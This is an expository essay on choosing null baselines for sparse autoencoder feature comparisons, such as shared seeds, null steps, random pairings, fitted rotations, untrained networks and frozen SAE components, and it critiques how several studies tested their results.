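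SAEs of the same size trained with the same seed can start with identical vectors, so latent 500 in one layer's SAE starts in the same direction as latent 500 in the next layer's. If training moves both only a little, they will still match at the end. Even if they move a long way, the common start may lead both SAEs to the same solution when several are equally good. The matches would then look like evidence that features persist between layers, and agreement between SAEs trained with independent seeds would be the wrong reference level for those matches.

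One can check for this by counting the latents that are matched to the latent with the same number. If the two SAEs' latents come in unrelated orders, a one-to-one matching produces one such pair on average, regardless of dictionary size. Thousands of such pairs would show that the shared seed influenced the result. The matches could still be correct, since a shared start can also help two SAEs find the same real feature. To measure how much of the agreement remains without the shared seed, one has to retrain one of the SAEs from a new seed.

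Stability that comes from initialisation can also make a new method look better than it is. Archetypal SAEs tie their decoder vectors to examples from the data, and Li cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the stability of these SAEs partly to how they are initialised.

### The null step

Researchers who study how features change during training often train an SAE on one checkpoint (a saved version of the model), then start the SAE for each later checkpoint from the previous one. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) does this because activations change gradually during training, so continuing from the previous SAE is efficient and reduces noise. This approach also keeps the latents in order, so each one has an obvious counterpart at the next checkpoint.

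The SAE gets more training at every checkpoint, so its vectors would move even if the model stayed the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a set of data and code for an anonymous paper, isolates this movement by retraining the original model's SAE with the same recipe on activations from that model, which is kept frozen. Since the model hasn't changed, any drift must come from the retraining.

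Suppose the decoder vectors of adjacent checkpoints have an average cosine of 0.90. If the null step gives 0.91, nearly all of the apparent change in features would have happened even if the model had stayed the same. If the null step gives 0.99, most of the apparent change reflects a change in the model.

The study applied the control to five fine-tuning runs on school mathematics problems and repeated the null step with several seeds. It also chained seven null steps to measure how drift accumulates over a series of checkpoints. For JumpReLU SAEs at one layer, it reports a share of 95%, or 91% after correcting for latents that no longer changed. This appears to be the share of measured drift that retraining alone reproduces. The seeds vary only the SAE training, and all runs of a given type follow the same sequence of model checkpoints, so the results don't show how much drift would vary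 across repeated fine-tuning runs.

Stage-wise model diffing, an earlier method from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, separates the effects of changing the model from the effects of changing the text it processes, since fine-tuning usually changes both. The method fine-tunes the SAE in stages, changing either the text or the model at each stage, and tracks how the latents move. The stage that changes only the text resembles a null step because the model stays fixed. That stage alone can't distinguish the effect of new text from the effect of further SAE training, which would require another stage with neither the text nor the model changed.

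## Random pairing as a baseline across models

Different models have no common axes, so researchers can't compare their decoder vectors directly. They either pair features that fire on the same tokens or fit a map from one activation space to the other. Both methods select for agreement before measuring it, so some agreement will appear even between unrelated models.

### Rotated neurons and random SAEs

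Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they computed its correlation with every neuron in another model over 100 million tokens and kept the highest value. For a baseline, they multiplied the second model's activations in each layer by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the layer, and repeated the search over the resulting mixtures of neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

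best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture

averaged over the four other models.

For example, take a layer of 4,096 independent neurons with equal variance, one of which is a perfect counterpart of the neuron we want to match. Each mixture gives this counterpart a weight of around 1/64, and the best of 4,096 mixtures correlates with our neuron at about 0.06, so the excess correlation is about 0.94. Real neurons are correlated with each other, so the baseline is usually higher.

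The mixtures are made from the second model's real activations on the same tokens, so they still contain whatever the two models have in common, but along different axes. The baseline therefore tests whether the second model's individual neurons match the first model's neurons better than mixtures do. If two models represented identical features in directions unrelated to their neurons, the excess correlation would be close to zero.

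In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose this cut-off. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160m. Neurons above the cut-off fire rarely but strongly. The others usually have bell-shaped activations, as does a random mixture of many neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same baseline and cut-off to follow neurons above the cut-off through training.

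Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, applied the same search to SAE latents. They compared Pythia-160m, a Transformer, with Mamba-130m, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. For each Pythia latent, they looked for the most correlated latent in any Mamba layer, which meant choosing from about 590,000 candidates. Their baseline replaced the Mamba SAE with a random one that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity. They also ran the search against two reference levels:

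| Pythia-160m latents compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random SAE | 0.196 (99th percentile) |
| Mamba-130m | 0.681 |
| Pythia-160m trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia-160m, SAEs from another seed | 0.806 |

Mamba's score of 0.681 is 92% of the way from the random baseline (0.196) to the agreement between Pythia seeds (0.725). Changing the architecture therefore lowers agreement only slightly more than changing the seed does. Neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.291 against a random baseline of 0.078.

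Wang and colleagues noticed that pairs with higher correlations weren't always more alike in meaning, apparently because simple features are easier to match than complex ones. To allow for this, they subtracted the correlation of each latent's best match in the second Pythia model from that of its best match in Mamba. The difference was smaller than 0.05 for more than 60% of latents.

Both baselines repeat the search for the best partner, so they include the inflation that comes from having many candidates.

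### A score of 0.70 against 0.009

To compare the relations between latents across models, Lan and colleagues first needed pairs. They took their pairing rule from Bricken and colleagues, who had used activation correlations to compare latents from two one-layer models. The pipeline is:

1. Run both models on the same text. For the Gemma models this was 150 samples of 150 tokens, or 22,500 tokens in total.
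2. Pair each latent in SAE A with the latent in SAE B whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
3. Drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs whose top tokens include punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs that share none of their top five tokens.
4. Remove cases where several latents have the same partner.
5. Put the decoder vectors of the remaining latents into two matrices, so that row 1 of the first matrix is paired with row 1 of the second, and so on.
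6. Score the two matrices with RSA and with SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first reduces each matrix to its main directions.
7. Shuffle the pairing, recompute the scores, and repeat to obtain a null distribution.

The filters usually left 10% to 30% of the pairs. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, they reduced 32,768 latents to 4,796 pairs.

The most striking result came from comparing layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. The SVCCA score was 0.70, against an average of 0.009 for random pairings, and the RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairings. Middle layers generally scored highest. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Semantic Convergence*, where they compared these two models with a similar method.

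For comparison with the 0.70, Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.84. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.3, after filtering that kept only 7% of pairs. Two sets of SAEs trained on Pythia-70m from different seeds averaged only 0.376 when compared layer by layer, but these SAEs were trained on just 100 million tokens. SAE quality can evidently matter more than whether the models are the same.

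### Choosing partners before testing

Lan and colleagues borrowed random pairing from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who shuffled stimulus labels in representational similarity analysis (RSA). In RSA, the experiment fixes the pairing in advance because both systems see the same pictures. If the systems are unrelated, the true labelling is no better than any other, so the labels are exchangeable. Latents have no labels to pair them by, so the researcher searches 16,384 candidates for each latent and keeps the pairs that agree best. The chosen pairing therefore isn't exchangeable with a random one, even if the models are unrelated.

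The method pairs latents by their activations and scores the pairs by their decoder vectors. This avoids the crudest kind of circularity, where the same numbers select the pairs and score them. Random pairing would be a fair null if a latent's activations carried no information about its decoder vector, because choosing partners by activations then couldn't raise the score.

However, the two kinds of evidence are not independent, because an SAE learns its encoder and decoder together, and latents with similar decoder vectors often fire on similar text. Ghosh and colleagues prove that for two SAEs trained on the same model, matching by encoder and matching by decoder should eventually pick the same partners if training converges to a single best set of features.

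A comparison with random pairing can give a highly significant result even when two models share only the distinction between code and prose. In a hypothetical pair of dictionaries, half of the latents respond to something in computer code and half to something in prose, but no latent in one dictionary has a true counterpart in the other. In each dictionary, the decoder vectors of code latents lie at one end of the main axis and those of prose latents lie at the other. The search will mostly pair code latents with code latents, because they fire in the same documents. If 85% of pairs are of the same type, positions along the two main axes correlate at 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Random pairing gives a correlation of about zero, so the 0.70 would be highly significant.

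The filters are also applied before the test, and the null is built from the pairs that pass them. The correlation cut-off of 0.1 is low. If activations within a document correlate at 0.3, as in the earlier example of unrelated latents, the best of 16,384 unrelated candidates would typically reach a correlation of about 0.10 on 150 samples of 150 tokens. The cut-off would then remove only about half of the chance matches, and the requirement of a shared top token would have to exclude the rest.

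Lan and colleagues chose some of the filters partly because they raised the scores. Removing many-to-one matches raised the SVCCA score for one pair of Pythia layers from 0.03 to 0.35. In a small model trained on children's stories, dropping latents for full stops and padding raised the score between two SAEs from 0.73 to 0.94. They checked the second filter by dropping latents for seven randomly chosen tokens instead, which left the score at 0.73. So the gain didn't come merely from having fewer pairs, but a filter can still select for pairs that agree.

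Li's randomly re-paired latents never passed the deletion test. Li describes this result as the pass rate of a random matching between trained SAEs, and notes that it can't isolate the effect of learning the decoder vectors.

### How many shuffles

Lan and colleagues used 100 random pairings to test whole dictionaries, and most of the p-values they report are between 0.00 and 0.01. With 100 pairings, the smallest valid p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m have 55 pairs of layers after excluding the first layer of each. A Bonferroni correction for 55 tests would require a p-value of at most about 0.0009, which takes at least 1,099 random pairings. The comparison of Gemma 2 2B with 9B used only 10, so its p-value can't be lower than 0.09.

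More draws would almost certainly produce tiny p-values, because 0.70 is dozens of standard deviations above the random scores. Lan and colleagues found that 100 and 1,000 draws gave similar averages. The omitted search is a more serious problem, because adding draws cannot correct for it.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) includes the search in the null distribution for a related test. The test finds the latent whose average activation differs most between two conditions and compares that difference with the largest difference across all latents in each of 200 permutations. The real difference was 31.55, while the largest differences in the permutations averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. The correct p-value is 1/201, just below the reported limit of 0.005.

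### Concept groups and the number of features

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents for a single concept. They had GPT-4 list keywords for concepts such as emotions, edited the lists by hand, and selected latents whose top tokens included a keyword. In Test 1, they shuffled the pairing within the group, and in Test 2, they drew random groups of the same size.

The SVCCA results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m are in the table below. The last column is a benchmark calculated as

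0.8 / √(n − 1)

which is the average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers.

| Concept | Latents n | Real pairing | Shuffled pairing | 0.8 / √(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
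| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The chance score triples as the groups get smaller, so the raw scores aren't comparable. Emotions score 0.83 with 24 latents, about 4 standard deviations above zero. Time has a lower score, 0.59, but with 228 latents that is about 9 standard deviations above zero.

The close fit of the last two columns also suggests that the SVCCA score depends on a single direction in each dictionary. With 24 latents, canonical correlation analysis would give a chance score well over 0.2 if it used two directions per side, and about 0.6 if it used ten. If this reading is right, a score of 0.70 means that latents have similar positions along one main axis, as in the example of code and prose, and gives little information about the rest of the space. Dependence on a single direction would also explain why the RSA scores, which use all directions, are much lower, and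 why removing some pairs could move a score from 0.03 to 0.35.

Every group in the table passed Test 1. The countries group for Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, which is not in the table, failed it with a score of 0.39 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs (p = 0.07). The shuffle may be slightly too lenient, because several latents often respond to the same word. The 24 emotion latents in Pythia-70m cover only 13 keywords, with four latents firing on "free" and four on "pain". If latents for the same word have similar decoder vectors, the effective sample size is closer to 13, which would raise the chance score to about 0.23.

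All groups passed Test 2, but random groups lack a common concept and their latents aren't paired by correlation. Because random groups differ from concept groups in both ways, passing the test doesn't establish that the concept matters. Lan and colleagues suggest the missing comparison, which is to draw the same number of well-correlated pairs from the whole dictionary.

### Repeating the whole pipeline

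A better null breaks the link between the models at the start and then repeats everything:

1. Permute whole documents in model B, using the same permutation for all latents.
2. Recompute the correlations and choose new partners.
3. Apply all the filters again. If document 7 in B now sits opposite document 3 in A, the top tokens of B's latents must come from document 3 as well.
4. Score the decoder vectors of the surviving pairs.
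5. Repeat at least 999 times. To test the best pair of layers, keep the best score from each repetition.

Far fewer pairs will probably pass the filters in the null. This difference is informative, but it makes the scores hard to compare, since the chance score is about 0.11 for 50 pairs and 0.015 for 3,000. One solution is to relax the filters in the null until it has as many pairs as the real comparison, for instance by keeping the 3,000 most correlated pairs.

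This null would still not reveal the problem of code and prose, because permuting documents freely also breaks the agreement on document type. Permuting only among documents of the same type preserves it. In the example, code latents would still match code latents, and the null scores would be about 0.70, the same as the real score. An alternative that needs less computation starts from the original pairs and swaps partners only among latents that fire in the same types of document and about equally often.

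*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compares features from different multimodal models over 13,383 time points of the television series *Friends*. To build its null, it shifts all of one model's time series together and solves the one-to-one matching again after each shift. However, it compares only features that align with brain activity. If both models' features track the same brain responses, they will tend to correlate with each other for that reason, and the paper doesn't repeat this selection on the shifted data.

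### Fitted rotations

The alternative to pairing features is to align the activation spaces first. If both models have the same width, an orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the rotation (or reflection) R that brings B's activations as close as possible to A's on the same tokens. Let X and Y be the centred activations of A and B. The singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ then gives the solution

R = UVᵀ

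In 512 dimensions, a rotation has 130,816 adjustable parameters, which is enough to fit some agreement by chance. For unrelated isotropic activations with d dimensions and many more than d tokens, the average correlation after fitting is about

0.85 × √(d / n)

The chance correlation on the documents used to fit the rotation is 0.08 for 65,536 independent tokens. It rises to 0.21 if dependence within documents reduces the effective sample size to 8,192. On new documents it would be about zero, so the first safeguard is to fit the rotation on some documents and evaluate it on others.

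McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used such fits to transfer SAEs between models trained from different seeds. One experiment used nine versions of Pythia-70m, and another used a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. An SAE applied directly to another seed's activations often did worse than predicting the average activation. With a rotation fitted on a single batch, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in Pythia and about 98% in the small model. The accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, concludes that the features are the same up to an unknown random rotation.

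The paper reports neither a held-out evaluation of the rotation nor a fit to shuffled pairs. The shuffled fit matters because high explained variance requires little more than data with about the right mean and covariance. In the small model, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that matched the activations in both. A rotation fitted to mismatched tokens might achieve much of the same match, because chance correlations are largest between high-variance directions, so the fit tends to line those directions up.

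McCann also found that the fitted rotations look uniformly random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for random rotations in 512 dimensions. This result is consistent with the models being rotated copies of each other, but it is equally consistent with the models sharing nothing, because fitting unrelated isotropic activations would also produce uniformly random rotations.

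The decoder vectors are harder to explain. Before any rotation, they matched across Pythia seeds with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' axes are randomly rotated, even identical features should match only as well as random directions do, with an average best cosine of about 0.16 for 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions. Perhaps the SAEs all started from the same initial vectors and barely changed, which is plausible because they trained on only 65,536 tokens. Counting how many latents best match the latent with the same index in the other SAE would test this.

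The firing patterns are better evidence for shared features. McCann ran one SAE on its own model's activations and on another seed's, and correlated each latent's firing strengths across tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after. Noise with the right covariance couldn't produce the higher correlations, because it has no relation to the individual tokens. The models therefore probably share a good deal, though far less than the explained variance suggests.

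A complete test would fit the rotation on one set of documents and measure firing correlations on another. It would then permute the documents of one model, refit the rotation, and measure the correlations in the same way. Comparing models of different widths requires a general linear map instead of a rotation. Such a map has more parameters, so the held-out documents and the permuted baseline matter even more.

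The same comparison would work for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann found that these vectors transferred badly between Pythia seeds without a rotation, and the post predicts that rotating them first would help. If it does help, but a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs doesn't, the benefit must come from what the two models share about particular tokens.

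## Untrained networks and frozen components as baselines

All the cross-model baselines above compare trained networks, so they can't show whether training produced the similarity. Testing this requires an untrained network with the same architecture and inputs but random weights. If it scores as high as the trained network, the similarity exists but doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

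### What random weights preserve

An untrained network doesn't produce noise. It responds to the same input in the same way every time, and it responds similarly to similar inputs. Consider a very wide layer that multiplies its input by normally distributed random weights and sets negative results to zero. If the angle between two inputs of equal length is θ, the cosine similarity of the layer's two responses is

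(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

| Cosine similarity of the inputs | After one random layer | After two random layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

In an untrained network, responses to different inputs become more alike with depth, but the ranking of input pairs by similarity stays the same. Two untrained networks with different random weights will therefore have the most similar responses to the same pairs of inputs. If their layers are wide enough, an RSA score based on rank correlations will be close to 1 and will look highly significant in a permutation test that shuffles the input labels.

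### Untrained networks as models of the brain

Neuroscientists often find that untrained networks predict brain activity well. Cadena et al. (2019), in *How Well Do Deep Neural Networks Trained on Object Recognition*, used the activations of an image classifier to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in four visual areas of the mouse brain. The same classifier with random weights predicted them equally well. They suggest that object recognition may be the wrong training task for models of mouse vision, unlike models of primate vision, and that a good model may need training on behaviour that matters to mice. The result is disputed because others who re-examined models of rodent visual cortex found that some form of training was vital.

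In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models and concluded that architecture appears to contribute substantially to how well a model fits brain data. Pasquiou et al., in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal*, reported an average improvement from training of around 50%, so an untrained model would reach about two thirds of the trained model's score.

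One explanation is that the architecture is a useful prior. A transformer combines each word with the words before it even when its weights are random, and the brain has to do something similar. If this explanation is right, an untrained model's high score is a finding about the brain.

The alternative is that the measure is weak. These studies fit a regression from thousands of activations to each brain response. In an untrained network, those activations are random mixtures of the input, and together they will contain almost any simple property of a sentence, such as its length. The regression can then use whichever properties predict the brain response. Feghhi and colleagues found evidence for this in data from people reading short passages, where untrained language models explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position did. The random train-test splits discussed earlier can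 also help an untrained model, because sentences from the same passage share words and so produce similar activations.

I think the evidence for language currently favours the weak measure, at least for that dataset.

Comparing several untrained architectures with a simple baseline of length, position and word identity could distinguish the two explanations, since an architecture should beat that baseline only if it provides a useful prior.

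Training also contributes to a model's similarity to the brain. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) uses functional MRI and MEG recordings of 102 people reading 400 isolated sentences, which avoids the problem of shared passages. It estimates the separate contributions of architecture, training and performance, and finds that similarity to the brain depends mainly on how well a model predicts words from context. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) reports that a developmentally realistic amount of training is enough for models to predict brain responses.

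Even the part of the score that training adds doesn't establish that models and brains share an objective. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* (Antonello and Huth, 2024), the language-model representations that best predicted future words were worse models of the brain than other representations. Antonello and Huth propose that language models fit brain data because they capture a wide variety of linguistic phenomena.

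### SAEs on language models with random weights

The same control has produced an awkward result for SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of these models:

- **Everything re-randomised.** Normally distributed noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
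- **Embeddings kept.** The same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the matching weights at the output.
- **Step 0.** The model has the weights it had before training began.
- **Noise control.** The model keeps its trained weights but receives a new random vector for every token, so the word "cat" never looks the same twice.

They then measured how well Llama 3.1 70B could describe what each latent responds to. The model wrote a description of each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the description to classify whether the right tokens were marked in a set of texts. The score is the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

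Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, lists these scores for Pythia-6.9b:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 |
| Everything re-randomised | 0.87 |
| Embeddings kept | 0.87 |
| Step 0 | 0.88 |
| Noise control | 0.50 |

The random models score higher than the trained one. Their latents mostly fire on a single token, which is easy to describe. One latent from a re-randomised model fired on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Another fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

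SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's. The re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than Step 0 did, possibly because they keep the overall size of the trained weights. Papers that use an "untrained" baseline should therefore specify how its weights were drawn.

The description score is also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token. These explained much less variance than the standard SAEs, but their description scores were similar.

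Part of the reason may be that random weights preserve sparse structure in the input. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions plus noise, or x = Dz + ε, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

A random linear map turns a sum of a few directions into another sum of a few directions, with the same coefficients z. Token identity is a sparse feature of this kind, so an SAE can recover it from a random layer. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks add sparsity. In toy experiments, pure noise became easier to reconstruct from a few latents after passing through a small random network. They leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in transformers.

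### What still separates trained from random models

To measure how specific a latent is to one token, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity. If pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random models, so deeper layers of the random models didn't produce more complex latents.

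The noise control had the highest entropy, but its latents fired on many unrelated tokens and no description fitted them, so high entropy isn't enough by itself. On Pythia-6.9b, only the trained model had latents that combined high entropy with a good description. One of these latents fired on several words in phrases about economic development.

Defenders of SAEs made much the same point in reply, arguing that single-token latents explain the high scores and that the control wasn't new. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents and others that fired in seemingly arbitrary contexts. In that study, description scores did separate the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues see this as compatible with their own results, since the random versions of their smallest models also scored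 relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as models grew.

In earlier work on chess, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A rare word is a sparse feature of text and also has a meaning, so an SAE can find something interpretable even in an untrained transformer. Useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be sparse in the same way.

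Single-token latents are a serious confound for feature matching. If two untrained models share a tokenizer, both may have a latent for "tasks", and the two latents will fire in the same places with a correlation close to 1. Permuting documents or pairing latents at random would not show that training played no part. Showing this would require training SAEs on two randomised models, repeating the whole matching procedure, and comparing the result with the one from the trained models. Reporting matches separately for latents with high entropy would also help.

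### A trained model against its randomised copy

As a related control for their cross-model comparison, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and on a randomised copy, then paired and scored the latents as before. The SAEs on the randomised copy explained 71% of the variance on average, close to the 75% for the original. But the SVCCA and RSA scores between the two sets of latents were very low, even for corresponding layers. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects structure that the models learned, rather than sparsity in the text.

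The randomised copy kept its trained embeddings, so it wasn't fully untrained. Both models therefore received identical token vectors, which should make agreement more likely and makes the low scores somewhat more convincing.

A bigger limitation is that only about 1% of the pairs (roughly 330 of 32,768) survived the filters. The SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained themselves generally kept only 2% to 4% of pairs, probably because they trained on so little text. The fair comparison is therefore with the average score of 0.376 between seeds on the original model. The drop is still clear, but smaller than a comparison with their best cross-model scores would suggest.

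The sample of text was also small. Many latents for rare words wouldn't fire even once in 40,000 tokens, and a latent that never fires can't be matched. The comparison could therefore miss many of the single-token latents that a trained and a random model share.

Finally, the control compares a trained model with a random one. It provides evidence against the idea that any transformer, trained or not, yields the same latents from the same text. It doesn't measure how well two random models would match each other, which is the baseline needed for the single-token latents.

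### Freezing parts of the SAE

An untrained network removes the network's learning but leaves the SAE free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse. They kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors keep their random starting values. The SAE learns its decoder vectors and the thresholds at which latents fire.
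- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.

A synthetic test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions gave reason to doubt the usual measures. SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. In this test, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 60% of all feature activity, which helps explain why the reconstruction was so good.

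On Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared the frozen SAEs with fully trained ones on three further measures:

| Measure | Frozen baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: does a description predict which texts activate a latent? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing: can one latent detect a concept, such as positive sentiment? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing: can changing latents alter one fact and leave related facts alone? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

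The scores in this table come from different baselines, so they don't show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones. The probing score comes from a frozen decoder, while the editing score and apparently the interpretability score come from the soft-frozen decoder, which isn't random.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

Suppose a latent's decoder vector starts at s, and the feature it should represent points along t, at right angles to s. Both have length 1. The vector

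v = 0.8s + 0.6t

also has length 1, and its cosine similarity with s is 0.8, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine similarity with the target is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is about 29 standard deviations above the average for a random direction.

The SAE can reach a slightly higher cosine if the latent that moves is the one that starts closest to the target. Among 73,728 random starting vectors, the closest typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given target. Moving that vector as far as the constraint allows raises its cosine to 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × √(1 − 0.09²), or about 0.67, just below the usual cut-off of 0.7 for calling two latents the same.

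Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any decoder vector can reach a given feature direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct if "reach" means pointing exactly at the feature. But the vectors could still learn, since they can move most of the way toward it.

The constraint also applies to each vector separately, while the reconstruction adds up about 160 of them. In the extreme case where all 160 are equally active and their learned parts point towards the same target, those parts add up to 160 × 0.6 = 96. The random parts point in unrelated directions and add up to only about 0.8 × √160 = 10, so the total points almost exactly at the target.

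Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table below adds their fully trained and fully frozen decoders for comparison. All of them start from isotropic random vectors and use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest firing strengths across a batch of inputs.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a target at right angles | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
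|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

They take the stability of the probing and editing scores between 0.80 and 0.95 as a sign that these measures are insensitive to what the SAE learned. But in the last row, where the vectors can't move at all, the editing score drops by 0.12 and explained variance by 0.26, which suggests that editing does depend on what the SAE learned. Small movements evidently make a large difference, so learning accounts for much of the soft-frozen SAE's success. The probing score, however, is about the same whether or not the decoder can move.

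The soft-frozen baseline still supports the narrower conclusion that good scores don't guarantee that an SAE's decoder directions are accurate. An SAE can score well even though its decoder vectors are at most moderately aligned with the features they are supposed to represent.

### Results with fully frozen components

The fully frozen variants give a cleaner test of what requires learning, and reconstruction clearly does. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, freezing the encoder lowered explained variance to at most 48%, below the 57% for covariance-matched frozen decoders. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons across layers, models and baselines.

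Sparse probing depends much less on a trained SAE:

| Model and layer | Fully trained | Best frozen decoder | Best frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the frozen SAEs keep 62% to 87% of the trained SAEs' advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. Chance correlation can't be the whole explanation if the probe is scored on new examples, where it would disappear. The language model itself is trained, so even a random direction in its activation space picks up some of what it has learned. The baseline therefore casts doubt on whether the SAE isolates concepts, but not on whether the model represents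 them.

In the causal editing test on layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen encoder scored 0.64 and the frozen decoder 0.56, well short of the trained SAE's 0.72. On layer 19 and on Llama, all variants scored between 0.48 and 0.53, but there the measure hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one. The score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs on Llama failed completely, explaining none of the variance and leaving the probe at exactly 0.500, and it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same type.

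The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for interpretability because the score depends only on when a latent fires, and both decoder baselines let the encoder learn when to fire. With a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some random directions in a trained model are therefore interpretable, but the near-tie of 0.87 and 0.90 doesn't extend to the frozen encoder.

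Tests of single latents could miss what training contributes if SAE latents represent concepts in groups. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and manipulate latents individually, and that the frozen baselines also do well when the probe uses five latents. On layer 12 of Gemma, accuracy was 0.85 for the trained SAE, 0.80 for the frozen decoder and 0.73 for the frozen encoder. They call these gaps marginal, but the frozen decoder makes about a third more errors than the trained SAE, and the frozen encoder nearly 80% more.

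Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with several seeds, and judging the gap on each measure separately.

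## Inflated baselines and the errors they cause

The soft-frozen decoder came close to a trained one partly because its vectors could still learn. "Inflated" can describe such a baseline, but people also use the word for CKA, which gives high scores to wide layers of unrelated random numbers. The two problems cause opposite errors: unrelated networks seem alike when chance similarity is high and nobody reports it, while a null that keeps part of the relation under test makes networks that do share something seem to share nothing.

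### High chance similarity and contaminated nulls

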